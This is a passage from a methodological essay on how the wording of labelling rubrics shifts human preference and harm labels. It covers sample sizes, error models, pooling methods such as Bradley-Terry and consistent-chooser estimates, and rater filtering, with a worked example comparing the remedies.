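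The assumed 20% is realistic for hard questions, since one person's two answers to a contested kidney pair would differ about that often even if the wording stayed the same. If only 5% of raters switched, all in one direction, 155 raters would be enough. If raters' answers under the two wordings were unrelated, about half would switch and n would again be about 1,570, though each person would answer twice. An organisation can start with a guess at the switching rate and correct it after the first few hundred raters. If it looks only at how many people switched, and not in which direction, it learns nothing about the result. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* develops this idea for medical tests.

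Equivalence takes more raters than detection, and the number rises steeply if there is a small real shift or the margin is tight:

| Aim, with 80% power | Different raters, per wording | Same raters, 20% switching |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a shift of 5 points | 1,570 | 625 |
| Establish a shift under 5 points when it is really 0 | 1,710 | 685 |
| Establish a shift under 5 points when it is really 2 | 3,430 | 1,370 |
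| Establish a shift under 2.5 points when it is really 0 | 6,850 | 2,740 |

The savings in the last column are riskier when the test is meant to show that the two wordings produce equivalent labels, because raters who remember and repeat their first answers make equivalence easier to show.

#### When each rater labels many items

Few organisations will buy 3,140 labels for a single item. They are more likely to test the pooled share over a sample of items, with each rater labelling dozens. Each rater then influences many labels, as an interviewer influences many answers, so the required number of labels is multiplied by the same factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per rater and ρ is the correlation between two labels from the same rater.

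With ρ = 0.1, which corresponds to individual rates of "harmful" that vary by about 16 points around an average of 50%, detecting a shift of 5 points takes:

| Items per rater | Labels per wording | Raters per wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,570 | 1,570 |
| 10 | 2,980 | 298 |
| 50 | 9,260 | 185 |
| 200 | 32,800 | 164 |

Giving each rater more items greatly reduces the number of raters needed at first, but soon makes little difference. The test needs at least 1,570 × 0.1, or 157, raters, however many items each one labels. These figures slightly overstate the number needed, because both groups label the same items and the differences between items cancel out.

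An analyst who ignores the correlation among each rater's labels will find effects that don't exist. With 50 items per rater, the true standard error is about 2.4 times the one calculated as if every label were independent, so a difference that seems to be three standard errors from zero is only about 1.25 standard errors away.

When the same raters use both wordings, their general severity cancels out of the comparison. The remaining variation comes from noise and from any differences in how raters react to the change. If the shift varies between raters with a standard deviation of 8 points, and each rater labels 50 items under each wording, about 50 raters are enough to detect an average shift of 5 points.

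### Splitting the variation into its sources

Analysts can use generalizability theory to estimate all the parts of the error model from a single experiment. *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* explains that they divide the variation in scores between the object of measurement and one or more facets, which are the conditions of measurement. For preference labels, the items are the object of measurement, and raters and wordings are facets.

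A facet, such as rubric wording, is random if the conditions in the study could be exchanged for others of the same kind, and fixed if they are the only ones of interest. An organisation choosing between two existing rubrics can treat wording as fixed and compare the two. If it wants to know how much its results depend on which of many possible wordings it happened to use, wording is a random facet and the study needs a sample of wordings.

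Which sources an analyst can separate depends on who labels what:

| Design | What the analyst can separate |
|---|---|
| One wording, several raters per item | Raters' tendencies from item values, with wording effects hidden inside both |
| Several wordings, different raters for each | Common and item-by-wording effects as well |
| Several wordings, same raters for all | Each rater's own reaction to a wording as well |
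| The same, with some items repeated under one wording | Lasting disagreement about an item from passing noise |

Most labelling projects use the design in the first row, which overstates the reliability of their labels. Suppose 20 raters score every post for harm. The posts' average values have a variance of 0.80, the item-by-wording effect has a variance of 0.05, and the noise in a single label has a variance of 0.60, or 0.03 after averaging over 20 raters. The share of the variance in the pooled scores that reflects real differences between posts is 0.80/0.88, or 91%. An analyst with only one wording cannot separate the item-by-wording variance from the variance between posts, and so reports 0.85/0.88, or 97%. With 100 raters, the analyst reports 99% when the real figure is 93%.

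Vispoel, Lee and Chen (2026), in *Quantifying Effects of Item Wording and Multiple Sources of Measurement Error*, found something similar in a questionnaire. They asked 1,796 students to respond to ten statements about their own appearance, half of them positive and half negative, on two occasions a week apart. Conventional reliability coefficients for the scores were excellent, between 0.92 and 0.93. But a model with separate terms for positive and negative wording fitted the responses much better than one without, and in that model wording accounted for 8.5% to 8.8% of the variance in total scores. A conventional coefficient can count this variance as accuracy because people who react strongly to negative statements do so across several answers and again a week later.

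This 8.5% measures how much people differ in their reactions to positive and negative statements, so a wording that moved everyone equally would add nothing to it. The positive and negative statements may also differ in content. The figure therefore doesn't predict the effect of rewording a rubric, but researchers can use the same method on rubrics by giving wording its own term and seeing how much variation it takes from the other terms.

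#### What the model of Chew and colleagues leaves out

Chew and colleagues tried out their breakdown of labelling error on 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators had decided for each pair whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and given their reasons. Two months later, the same annotators judged the collected labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

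Chew and colleagues defined an error in two ways. When an error meant a departure from the consensus, the chance of error varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 in log-odds) than between annotators (0.30) or rounds (0.22). When an error meant that annotators later rejected their own label and reason, the chance varied far more between annotators (1.19) than between items (0.05). The researchers conclude that much of the disagreement reflected lasting differences in how people interpreted the sentences. With only four annotators, however, the estimate of how much annotators vary is imprecise, and the true standard deviation could be several times larger than the estimate or little more than half of it. The researchers call for designs with more raters.

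Their model has no term for wording. They list instructions among the influences they left out, and leave the effects of task design to later work. If an instruction led all four annotators to misread an item, the consensus would change and the model would show no error. If only one annotator misread the instruction, and did so on every item, the misreading would count as a trait of that annotator. An organisation could then replace a good rater instead of rewriting the instruction.

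### How much of the spread comes from different raters

In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a hate speech experiment in which Kern and colleagues had given five layouts of a labelling task to different annotators. They calculated the standard deviation across layouts of the share of positive labels, which was 3.31 percentage points for offensive language and 2.70 for hate speech. They estimated that the total variance was 13 to 15 times what sampling alone would produce. All five layouts used the same definitions, so these figures measure the effect of layout, not wording, but an organisation could use the same calculation for wordings.

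Some of that spread must come from the annotators, because each layout had its own group of about 183 people. The multiple of 13 to 15 does not allow for this if it follows the paper's general definition, which takes sampling variance to be that of 3,000 independent labels. Suppose the share of tweets that an individual labels as offensive varies between annotators with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average of 183 annotators then has a standard error of about 1.5 points, even if the layout makes no difference. Subtracting this from the observed spread leaves

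√(3.31² − 1.48²) ≈ 3.0 points for offensive language
√(2.70² − 1.48²) ≈ 2.3 points for hate speech

On this assumption, differences between annotator groups account for only about 20% of the variance in the first case and 30% in the second.

For annotators alone to account for the differences between layouts in offensive-language labels, their individual rates would need a standard deviation of about 45 points. The largest possible value is about 50, which would mean that every annotator labelled either all tweets as offensive or none, so the layout did matter. How much it matters in general is less certain, because five layouts give only a rough estimate of the spread. Another group of annotators for one of the layouts would have replaced the assumed 20 points with a measurement.

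#### Why a pilot with language models is not enough

Testing wordings on language models is cheaper than testing them on human raters, but it may not show how people's labels will change. Reiter and colleagues had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs. Putting both labels in one task lowered the share of tweets that people labelled offensive by 5.98 percentage points but raised the models' share by an average of 2.67 points.

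The comparison is not exact because the figure for the models comes from the version that asked about offensive language first, whereas people saw the button for hate speech first. When the models were also asked about hate speech first, the average rise was only about 1.1 percentage points. In that version, GPT-4o-mini's share rose by 5 points and GPT-5.4's fell by 2.2, so an organisation that tested its layouts on one model could have predicted a rise or a fall depending on which model it picked. None of the seven models came close to the 6-point drop among people.

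The model results also show that repeating one design is a poor test of whether labels survive rewording. When the researchers ran the same model three times with the same design, the median kappa between runs was 0.91, but between designs it was 0.76. Piloting a rubric on a model may still help an organisation spot a clumsy sentence, but the organisation has to test the rubric on people to measure the size and direction of a shift.

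### Raters who read a criterion differently but consistently

Neither a retest nor the pooled share can show that some raters always take "helpful" to mean "kind". But these readings determine how a panel will react when the organisation changes the word.

Test designers call this problem differential item functioning. It occurs when people from two groups are alike in the quality being measured but still tend to answer an item differently. For labels, the analyst first matches the groups on overall strictness. Suppose nurses and teachers both call 40% of all posts harmful, but nurses call about 60% of the posts with medical advice harmful and teachers about 35%. Overall strictness cannot explain that gap. The nurses may know more about medicine, or they may take "harmful" to mean physical harm while teachers also count insults. If the gap closes when raters label physical harm separately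 under a new wording, the second explanation becomes more likely. The matching works only if most items are free of such differences, because the analyst uses the items to measure strictness.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, provide related evidence from existing ratings of harmful language. In one dataset, 262 people rated how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were. The researchers modeled each rater's severity and each comment's average rating, then looked for effects of age, gender and other traits. None had a clear effect by itself. An earlier analysis of the same dataset had found such effects, and Maurer and colleagues suggest they may have disappeared because the new model allows for individual severity. Without that allowance, 50 ratings from one harsh older rater count as 50 separate pieces of evidence that older people are harsh.

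The researchers did find that the older the raters were, the more their ratings depended on the presence of explicitly hateful words. Two age groups could therefore give the same average rating while responding to different things. This finding needs follow-up before it can be treated as settled, because the researchers searched through a very large number of possible effects and the patterns varied considerably between datasets. Everyone in the dataset also answered the same question, so the data can't show whether a rewording affects the age groups differently. To learn that, an organisation would have to assign wordings at random within each group.

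Comparing known groups of raters cannot reveal differences in interpretation that cut across those groups. To find them, an analyst can write pairs of answers for which each interpretation of the criterion would lead to a different choice, such as a warm but vague reply and a blunt one with clear instructions. A rater who chooses the warm reply in ten of twelve such pairs is probably judging kindness. The organisation can then count how many raters follow each interpretation under each wording, to see whether "useful" changes what raters look for or only how strict they are.

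Another remedy is to ask people how they read the question. In a cognitive interview, someone answers the question while thinking aloud, or the interviewer asks afterwards what they took a word to mean. If a fifth of raters share an unexpected reading, ten interviews with randomly chosen raters have an 89% chance of including at least one of them. If a tenth share it, the chance is 65%, and 20 interviews raise it to 88%. The interviews are cheap enough to hold before the main experiment, while the organisation can still change the wordings.

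Explanations that raters give after labelling cannot show how common a reading is or how far it moves the pooled label, and people may invent reasons that did not influence their choice. Written reasons collected during labelling, like those that Chew and colleagues analysed, are given closer to the moment of decision and cover more raters. But they take time, and Li and colleagues' raters needed twice as long when asked for a justification. An organisation could ask for reasons on a small share of the items, chosen from those where the majority label differed between two wordings but not between two groups given the same wording.

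## How to pool labels so that the result depends less on wording

An organisation that finds that wording affects its labels can rewrite the rubric, collect labels differently or pool them differently. Whichever it chooses, it has to decide how to handle raters who pick A under one wording and B under another.

### Averaging over several wordings

The simplest remedy is to divide the raters at random among several wordings and pool all their labels. In the error model, this divides the wording variance by the number of wordings if the wordings' effects are independent.

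When a question can be reversed, each version should go to half the raters. Suppose 10% of raters say yes to any question and the rest are split evenly between A and B. "Is A better than B?" then gives A 55% of the vote, while "Is B better than A?" gives B 55%. If half the raters get each version, these equal and opposite errors cancel, and A receives 50%, its share among the raters who judged the answers. The errors are less certain to cancel if half the raters are asked "Which is better?" and the other half "Which is worse?", because the second question may make raters look for faults, and the average then mixes two ways of judging.

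The order of presentation needs the same treatment. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) recommends counterbalancing the order when raters compare spoken replies, because the reply played last has extra influence (a recency effect). Eckman and colleagues point out that randomising the order of items stops one order from affecting every rater in the same way, though it doesn't remove order effects. The same is true of randomised wordings, since each rater still responds to the wording on the screen.

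With exactly two wordings, the average has a clear meaning. Consistent choosers vote the same way under both, and each rater who switches votes for A under one and B under the other. If c is the share of consistent choosers, then

average share for A = c × (A's share among consistent choosers) + (1 − c) × ½

The same option therefore always has the majority in the average as among the consistent choosers, whichever way the others switch, but its majority is smaller in the average. Goldin and Reck (2018) note in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* that this can change the outcome of a referendum that needs more than a simple majority. For example, if A gets 80% under one wording and 50% under the other, its average is 65%. If all the switchers moved in the same direction, 71% of the consistent choosers chose A. Under a two-thirds rule, A passes among the consistent choosers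 but fails on the average.

With three or more wordings, the majorities can differ, because a rater who picks A under two wordings out of three adds more to A's total than to B's. Whoever writes the list of wordings has some control over the result, even if every question is fair. In the opening medical query, averaging the 58% for "helpful" and the 41% for "of more use" gives A 49.5%, so B wins. If the organisation adds another "helpful" question that also gives 58%, A wins with 52.3%.

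An organisation can reduce the influence of wording by having several people write versions of the rubric independently, fixing the list of versions before labelling starts, and counting near-identical versions as one when it averages the results. The average then estimates the result of a typical version by such writers. But if raters take "helpful" and "of more use" to mean different things, the average combines answers to two different questions, which may not be what the organisation wants.

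Extra wordings are most useful for close pairs, where a small shift can change the majority. *Same Words, Different Judgments* gives a possible way to find such pairs in advance. A single human rating matched the whole panel's winner 76–78% of the time when AI ratings for the prompt were far apart, but only 49–52% of the time when they were close together.

### Adding wording terms to a model

Analysts can also estimate wording effects while they pool. In the Bradley-Terry model, they can give each answer a score that depends on the wording:

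P(A preferred to B under wording k) = exp(a + d_Ak + h_k) / (exp(a + d_Ak + h_k) + exp(b + d_Bk))

Here d_Ak is the amount by which wording k raises or lowers A's score, and h_k is the advantage an answer gets from being mentioned first in the question, as A is here. The formula has no term for overall severity because severity cancels out of comparisons. To make the estimates unique, analysts can require the d terms to sum to zero over the wordings for each answer, and over the answers for each wording. The scores a and b are then averages over the wordings.

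In the medical query, the difference between the scores is 0.32 under one wording and −0.36 under the other. If we ignore h_k, the average difference is −0.02, and the two wordings shift it by 0.34 in opposite directions. A's estimated share under an average wording is 49.5%, so the result is a near-tie with a large wording effect.

The data must have the right structure for these estimates:

| Term | What the data must contain |
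|---|---|
| Item-by-wording effect (d) | The same answers compared under every wording, with a chain of comparisons linking all the answers within each wording |
| Advantage of being mentioned first (h) | Comparisons in both orders under each wording |
| Differences between raters | Random assignment to wordings, or raters who each use several |

If one group of raters compares A with B for helpfulness and another compares C with D for usefulness, a large gap between C and D could come from the answers or from the word "useful", and no model can separate the two effects.

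The number of terms also grows quickly. With 50 answers and four wordings, the model has 49 × 3, or 147, item-by-wording effects to estimate. Analysts can pull small, uncertain estimates towards zero, or assume that the wording effect depends on one feature, such as length. The second approach needs only three wording terms, but it misses any effect unrelated to length.

The Dawid-Skene model estimates each rater's errors for each true label. For two labels, a version with wording terms could be

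log-odds that rater i answers "harmful" = α_it + ω_kt

where t is the post's true label, α_it is the rater's own tendency for posts of that kind, and ω_kt is the shift that wording k causes. Researchers have extended the model in similar ways before. Chew and colleagues describe GLAD, a 2009 model in which errors depend on both the difficulty of the item and the expertise of the rater.

An analyst can't use a wording term to determine which wording is right. Suppose 900 posts are clear cases, half of them harmful, and another 100 are borderline. Equal numbers of raters use each of two wordings, and nearly everyone calls the borderline posts harmful under the first and harmless under the second. Perhaps the first wording leads raters to overstate harm, or the second leads them to understate it. Both explanations fit the votes equally well. Posts with known labels would show which explanation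 is right, but organisations rarely have those when they are asking about preferences.

### Estimating what consistent choosers prefer

Goldin and Reck developed a method that can estimate the preferences of consistent choosers even if each person answers only once. They wrote about choices such as whether to join a pension plan, where the "frame" might be the default option, but the method also applies to two wordings of a question. It rests on four assumptions:

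| Assumption | Meaning for raters | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Frame separability | The answer that a rater prefers does not depend on the wording | "Helpful" and "useful" ask about different qualities |
| Frame exogeneity | The assignment of wordings is unrelated to how raters would answer under either one | Weekday raters get one wording and weekend raters the other |
| Consistency principle | A rater who would choose the same answer under both wordings prefers that answer | A rater mistakes length for quality under both wordings |
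| Frame monotonicity | If a wording changes raters' choices, it changes them all in the same direction | "Useful" moves some raters towards A and others towards B |

Random assignment guarantees exogeneity, but the organisation has to argue for the other three assumptions. Goldin and Reck illustrate separability with someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. The season isn't a frame, because it changes what the person wants.

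Suppose 62% of raters choose A when the question says "helpful" and 48% when it says "useful". If "helpful" only ever pushes raters towards A, the 48% who choose A without that push would also choose it with the push. The 38% who choose B despite the push would also choose B without it. The remaining 14% switch. A's share among consistent choosers is therefore

48 / (48 + 38) = 55.8%

The preferences of the 14% are unknown, so A's support in the whole group could be anywhere from 48%, if they all prefer B, to 62%, if they all prefer A. The method therefore gives an exact share for consistent choosers but only a range for the whole group.

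Now suppose "helpful" pushes some raters towards B. The same totals of 62% and 48% could then come from very different populations:

| Raters pushed towards B by "helpful" | Always choose A | Always choose B | Switch | A's share of consistent choosers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48% | 38% | 14% | 55.8% |
| 10% | 38% | 28% | 34% | 57.6% |
| 20% | 28% | 18% | 54% | 60.9% |
| 38% | 10% | 0% | 90% | 100% |

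The formula gives 55.8% in every row. Goldin and Reck prove that its result is always too close to 50% when monotonicity fails, because it counts half of the raters who go against the push as consistent supporters of A and the other half as consistent supporters of B. An organisation can still rely on the formula to find out which answer most consistent choosers prefer, but the range for the whole group widens to between 10% and 100%.

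An answer that wins under both wordings may still be the less popular one. Suppose 60% of raters choose A under one wording and 56% under the other, but only 26% choose A both times and 10% choose B both times. The other 64% switch. If 45% of all raters switch but prefer B, then B has the support of 55% of the group, including the 10% who always choose it.

Monotonicity is a strong assumption for contested items, because retest noise makes raters switch in both directions even when the wording has no effect. Asking each rater under both wordings would show who switches and in which direction. However, Goldin and Reck warn that the order of the two wordings can also affect raters' choices.

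Another weakness of the consistency principle is that a rater who always clicks the button for A looks perfectly consistent. If 5% of all raters do this, and they are among the 48% who seem always to prefer A, A's share among the other consistent raters drops from 55.8% to 53.1%. Swapping the buttons at random for each rater prevents these clicks from all favouring A.

#### From consistent choosers to everyone

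To estimate what the whole group prefers, the organisation has to know whether people who switch have different preferences from people who don't. Goldin and Reck studied this with pension data from an American firm, where 49% of new employees joined the plan when they had to opt in, compared with 86% when they had to opt out. By the formula, about 78% of consistent employees preferred to join. But they found that employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to their preference for the plan, so consistent employees were a poor stand-in for the rest.

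The organisation can adjust for raters' observable traits. Suppose half of the raters are nurses, 66% of whom choose A for "helpful" and 62% for "useful". Among the other raters, 58% and 34% do, so the overall figures are still 62% and 48%. A is the choice of 64.6% of consistent nurses and 44.7% of the other consistent raters. Applying each share to its whole group and averaging the two gives A 54.7%, slightly less than the unadjusted 55.8%. This works only if switching is unrelated to preference within each group. That may not be true, because raters who barely prefer one answer are probably more likely to switch.

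Goldin and Reck also propose changing how easily the frame influences people, without changing what they prefer. For example, an organisation could randomly give some raters more time. Suppose 62% of raters choose A under one wording and 48% under the other, and extra time changes these shares to 57% and 50%. Consistent choosers then rise from 86% to 93% of raters, and those who always choose A rise from 48% to 50%, so 2 of the 7 percentage points who became consistent prefer A. If the 7 points who still switch have similar preferences, 52% of the whole group prefers A.

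This calculation assumes that extra time helps raters act on preferences they already have. The kidney studies suggest that some people work out their preferences while answering, so extra time could change the preference they reach. In that case, the method compares two kinds of judgement rather than uncovering an existing preference.

### Requiring every wording to agree

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) define a preference without guessing what inconsistent people really want. A person unambiguously chooses A over B if they never choose B when A is available, whatever the "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that may influence the choice but are irrelevant to judging its result. A rubric's wording is a natural candidate for an ancillary condition, since a patient who receives answer A gets the same text whichever question the rater saw.

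If a person has chosen an option under conditions that count, the criterion never ranks something else as better for them. Bernheim and Rangel prove that it ranks more pairs than any other criterion with this property. It still leaves some pairs unranked, as when a rater picks A for "helpful" and B for "useful".

They also prove that one person's unambiguous choices cannot form a cycle, but this result requires choices from larger sets of options as well as pairs. Suppose a rater picks A over B, B over C and C over A. If the same rater picks A when offered all three, C no longer beats A unambiguously, and the cycle disappears. Labelling projects that collect only pairwise comparisons don't have these choices from larger sets.

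An organisation can turn the criterion into a pooling rule in at least two ways. It can declare an answer the winner only if most raters choose it under every wording. If A's share is 62% under one wording and 48% under the other, the pair is undecided. Or it can count only the raters who choose the same answer under every wording. Here 48 choose A, 38 choose B and 14 switch, so A leads but lacks a majority of the whole panel. Neither rule guarantees a consistent ranking. If a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even if rewording changes no one's choices.

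If rewording the rubric moves the vote by 14 points on every pair, the stricter rule does not decide any pair whose average vote is between 43% and 57%. That is about 14% of pairs if the average votes are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, but 70% if they are spread evenly from 40% to 60%.

When panels are small, sampling error leaves some pairs undecided even if wording has no effect. Suppose 55% of the population prefers A under all four wordings, and a separate panel of 101 raters uses each one. The probability that all four panels have a majority for A is only about one half. An organisation that uses the rule should therefore allow for sampling error, for example by counting a wording as a reversal only if its majority is clearly on the other side.

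Adding wordings can never settle an undecided pair, so one strange wording can block a verdict. Bernheim and Rangel let analysts exclude some choice situations but want them to justify each exclusion. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim bases exclusions on whether people understood how their options related to the outcomes they cared about. In his example, a woman picks a yellow box because she wrongly remembers that it contains bananas. An organisation could similarly exclude a wording if interviews show that raters overlooked the word "not", but it should not exclude one just because it dislikes the result.

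For numerical scores, the criterion suggests a range. In Bernheim's example, a person would accept various amounts between $3 and $5 in exchange for an object, depending on the framing. He concludes that the object is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to that person. Similarly, if a post's mean harm score ranges from 3.1 to 3.4 across the wordings, a moderator with a cut-off of 3.0 can act on it, but one with a cut-off of 3.2 has no clear answer.

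### Dropping or down-weighting inconsistent raters

Some organisations keep only the raters or labels that pass a consistency check. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022), for example, raters compared four pairs of items and estimated both the chance that X was better than Y and the chance that Y was better than X. The researchers excluded anyone whose two estimates for any pair added up to more than 110%. After this and other filters, 29 of the 60 raters remained.

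The excluded raters were less willing to put the chance of Y being better below 50% than to put the chance of X being better above 50%, although the two statements mean the same thing. The filter therefore removed people who reacted to the direction of the question. But it catches only pairs of estimates that are too high together. A rater who estimates 70% for X and 60% for Y fails, while one who estimates 20% for each passes.

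A rule that drops people after a single conflict can also remove careful raters. If raters change their answer 18% of the time when a question is repeated, this rule would drop about 55% of them after four repeated questions. Giving raters a lower weight for each conflict is less drastic, but it still reduces the influence of people who find the questions hard.

Another option is to drop labels instead of raters. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. "Slightly better" labels were less consistent, so the researchers tested models using only "much better" labels. This makes the test more reliable, but it leaves out the close pairs, whose labels are most likely to change with the wording.

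The main objection to filtering is that it changes whose views count. In the example with nurses, 96% of nurses and 76% of other raters are consistent, so dropping everyone who switches raises the nurses' share of the panel from 50% to about 56%. The organisation can restore the original balance by weighting, but only for traits it has recorded. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed, the more consistent raters were also harsher, so filtering would raise the average harm rating. The researchers leave open whether filtering or weighting would improve the systems trained on the labels.

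Goldin and Reck observe that if inconsistent people have no preferences that matter, an organisation needs only the consistent choosers' share. If they do have such preferences, dropping them is harder to defend. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or down-weighting answers from people with no real opinion, but improving the question when people form preferences on the spot or when the instrument fails. These cases are hard to tell apart, and the paper's own classification of unstable scores relied heavily on judgement.

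Filters that compare raters with the majority can also remove genuine minority views. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) found that, with most of the methods it tested, removing more annotators narrowed the range of opinions without getting better at removing spammers. Spammers were often less random than other annotators. *ARTICLE* (2024) judges annotators by their self-consistency, so that unusual but steady views can be kept, but a spammer who always gives the same answer would also look consistent. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, lists "post-hoc filtering as diversity-washing" among its themes.

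If an organisation does filter, it makes more sense to filter item by item. In the data on harmful requests, inconsistency depended more on the theme than on the rater, so someone who is inconsistent about privacy may be consistent about violence.

### Clearer criteria, training and discussion

An organisation can try to make all raters understand the question in the same way, instead of correcting the labels afterwards. Eckman and colleagues say that survey teams sometimes spend weeks or months drafting and testing questions for this purpose, and they expect similar testing to improve instructions for annotators.

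Clarification works best when a wording effect comes from misunderstanding. If raters overlook a "not", a shorter sentence will help whatever they prefer. Clarification works less well when a word has several reasonable meanings. Suppose the organisation defines the criterion as "the reader can act on the answer", and raters then give A 41% under both "helpful" and "useful". The 17-point wording effect disappears, but a definition that also counts kindness might have given A 58% under both words. The 17-point difference now depends on the choice of definition, and a test that only compares "helpful" with "useful" cannot detect it.

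A good definition helps only if raters use it. Eckman and colleagues report that survey respondents often skip instructions, especially when they think they already understand the concept, and that annotators sometimes rely too heavily on examples. In Chiang and Lee's word-marking experiment, for instance, the choice of examples changed how much text annotators marked.

Training can make raters read the definition and practise applying it, but it can also teach them the trainer's interpretation. To find out which has happened, an organisation could train several groups with independently written materials and then give each group both wordings. If the groups give similar labels, training has reduced the dependence on wording. If each group is internally consistent but the groups differ, the labels now depend on the training materials instead of the wording of the question.

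Discussion might help raters discover that they understand a word differently, but it can also reduce the number of independent judgements. If 100 raters discuss each item in groups of ten and every group reaches a consensus, the organisation has ten independent opinions, and the standard error of a close vote rises from 5 points to about 16. Discussing the criterion and then voting on the items separately avoids some of this loss. Raters may also agree less after a discussion, as the annotators in the study by Munir and colleagues did after discussing their own experience with a chatbot. That study varied the discussion and not the wording, so it cannot show whether discussion makes raters less sensitive to rewording.

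Letting raters say they have no opinion could reduce meaningless answers, but they may not use the option. In an experiment that Eckman and colleagues describe, half of the annotators could answer "don't know". Fewer than 3% did so, and the distribution of labels didn't change.

### The remedies applied to one small dataset

Suppose 100 raters compare the same two answers under three wordings: "Which is more helpful?", "Which helps more?" and "Which is of more use to the person asking?" Suppose also that the raters represent their population exactly, so there is no sampling error.

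| Number of raters | "More helpful" | "Helps more" | "Of more use" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | A | A | A |
| 20 | A | A | B |
| 4 | A | B | B |
| 40 | B | B | B |
| **Total for A** | **60** | **56** | **36** |

The remedies give different results:

| Method | A's share | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| "More helpful" alone | 60% | A |
| Average of the three wordings | 50.7% | A |
| Average with the two "help" wordings sharing one weight | 47.0% | B |
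| Bradley-Terry model with wording terms | 50.6% | A |
| Consistent choosers only, or dropping everyone who switches | 47.4% | B |
| Counting raters who switch at half weight | 49.2% | B |
| Majority required under every wording | 36% to 60% | Undecided |
| Training that makes everyone judge as they now do for "of more use" | 36% | B |

The consistent-chooser method would give 47.4% even if each rater had seen only one wording, because no rater in this dataset switches in the opposite direction to the others when the wording changes. The lowest total for A therefore gives the number of raters who always choose A (36), and the highest gives the number who always choose B (40).

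Each of these 76 raters votes the same way whichever method the organisation uses, so the result depends on the other 24. A simple average of the three wordings splits their votes about 14.7 for A and 9.3 for B, just enough for A to win. Dropping the 24 raters leaves B ahead by 40 to 36, and training them to judge by "of more use" gives all 24 votes to B.
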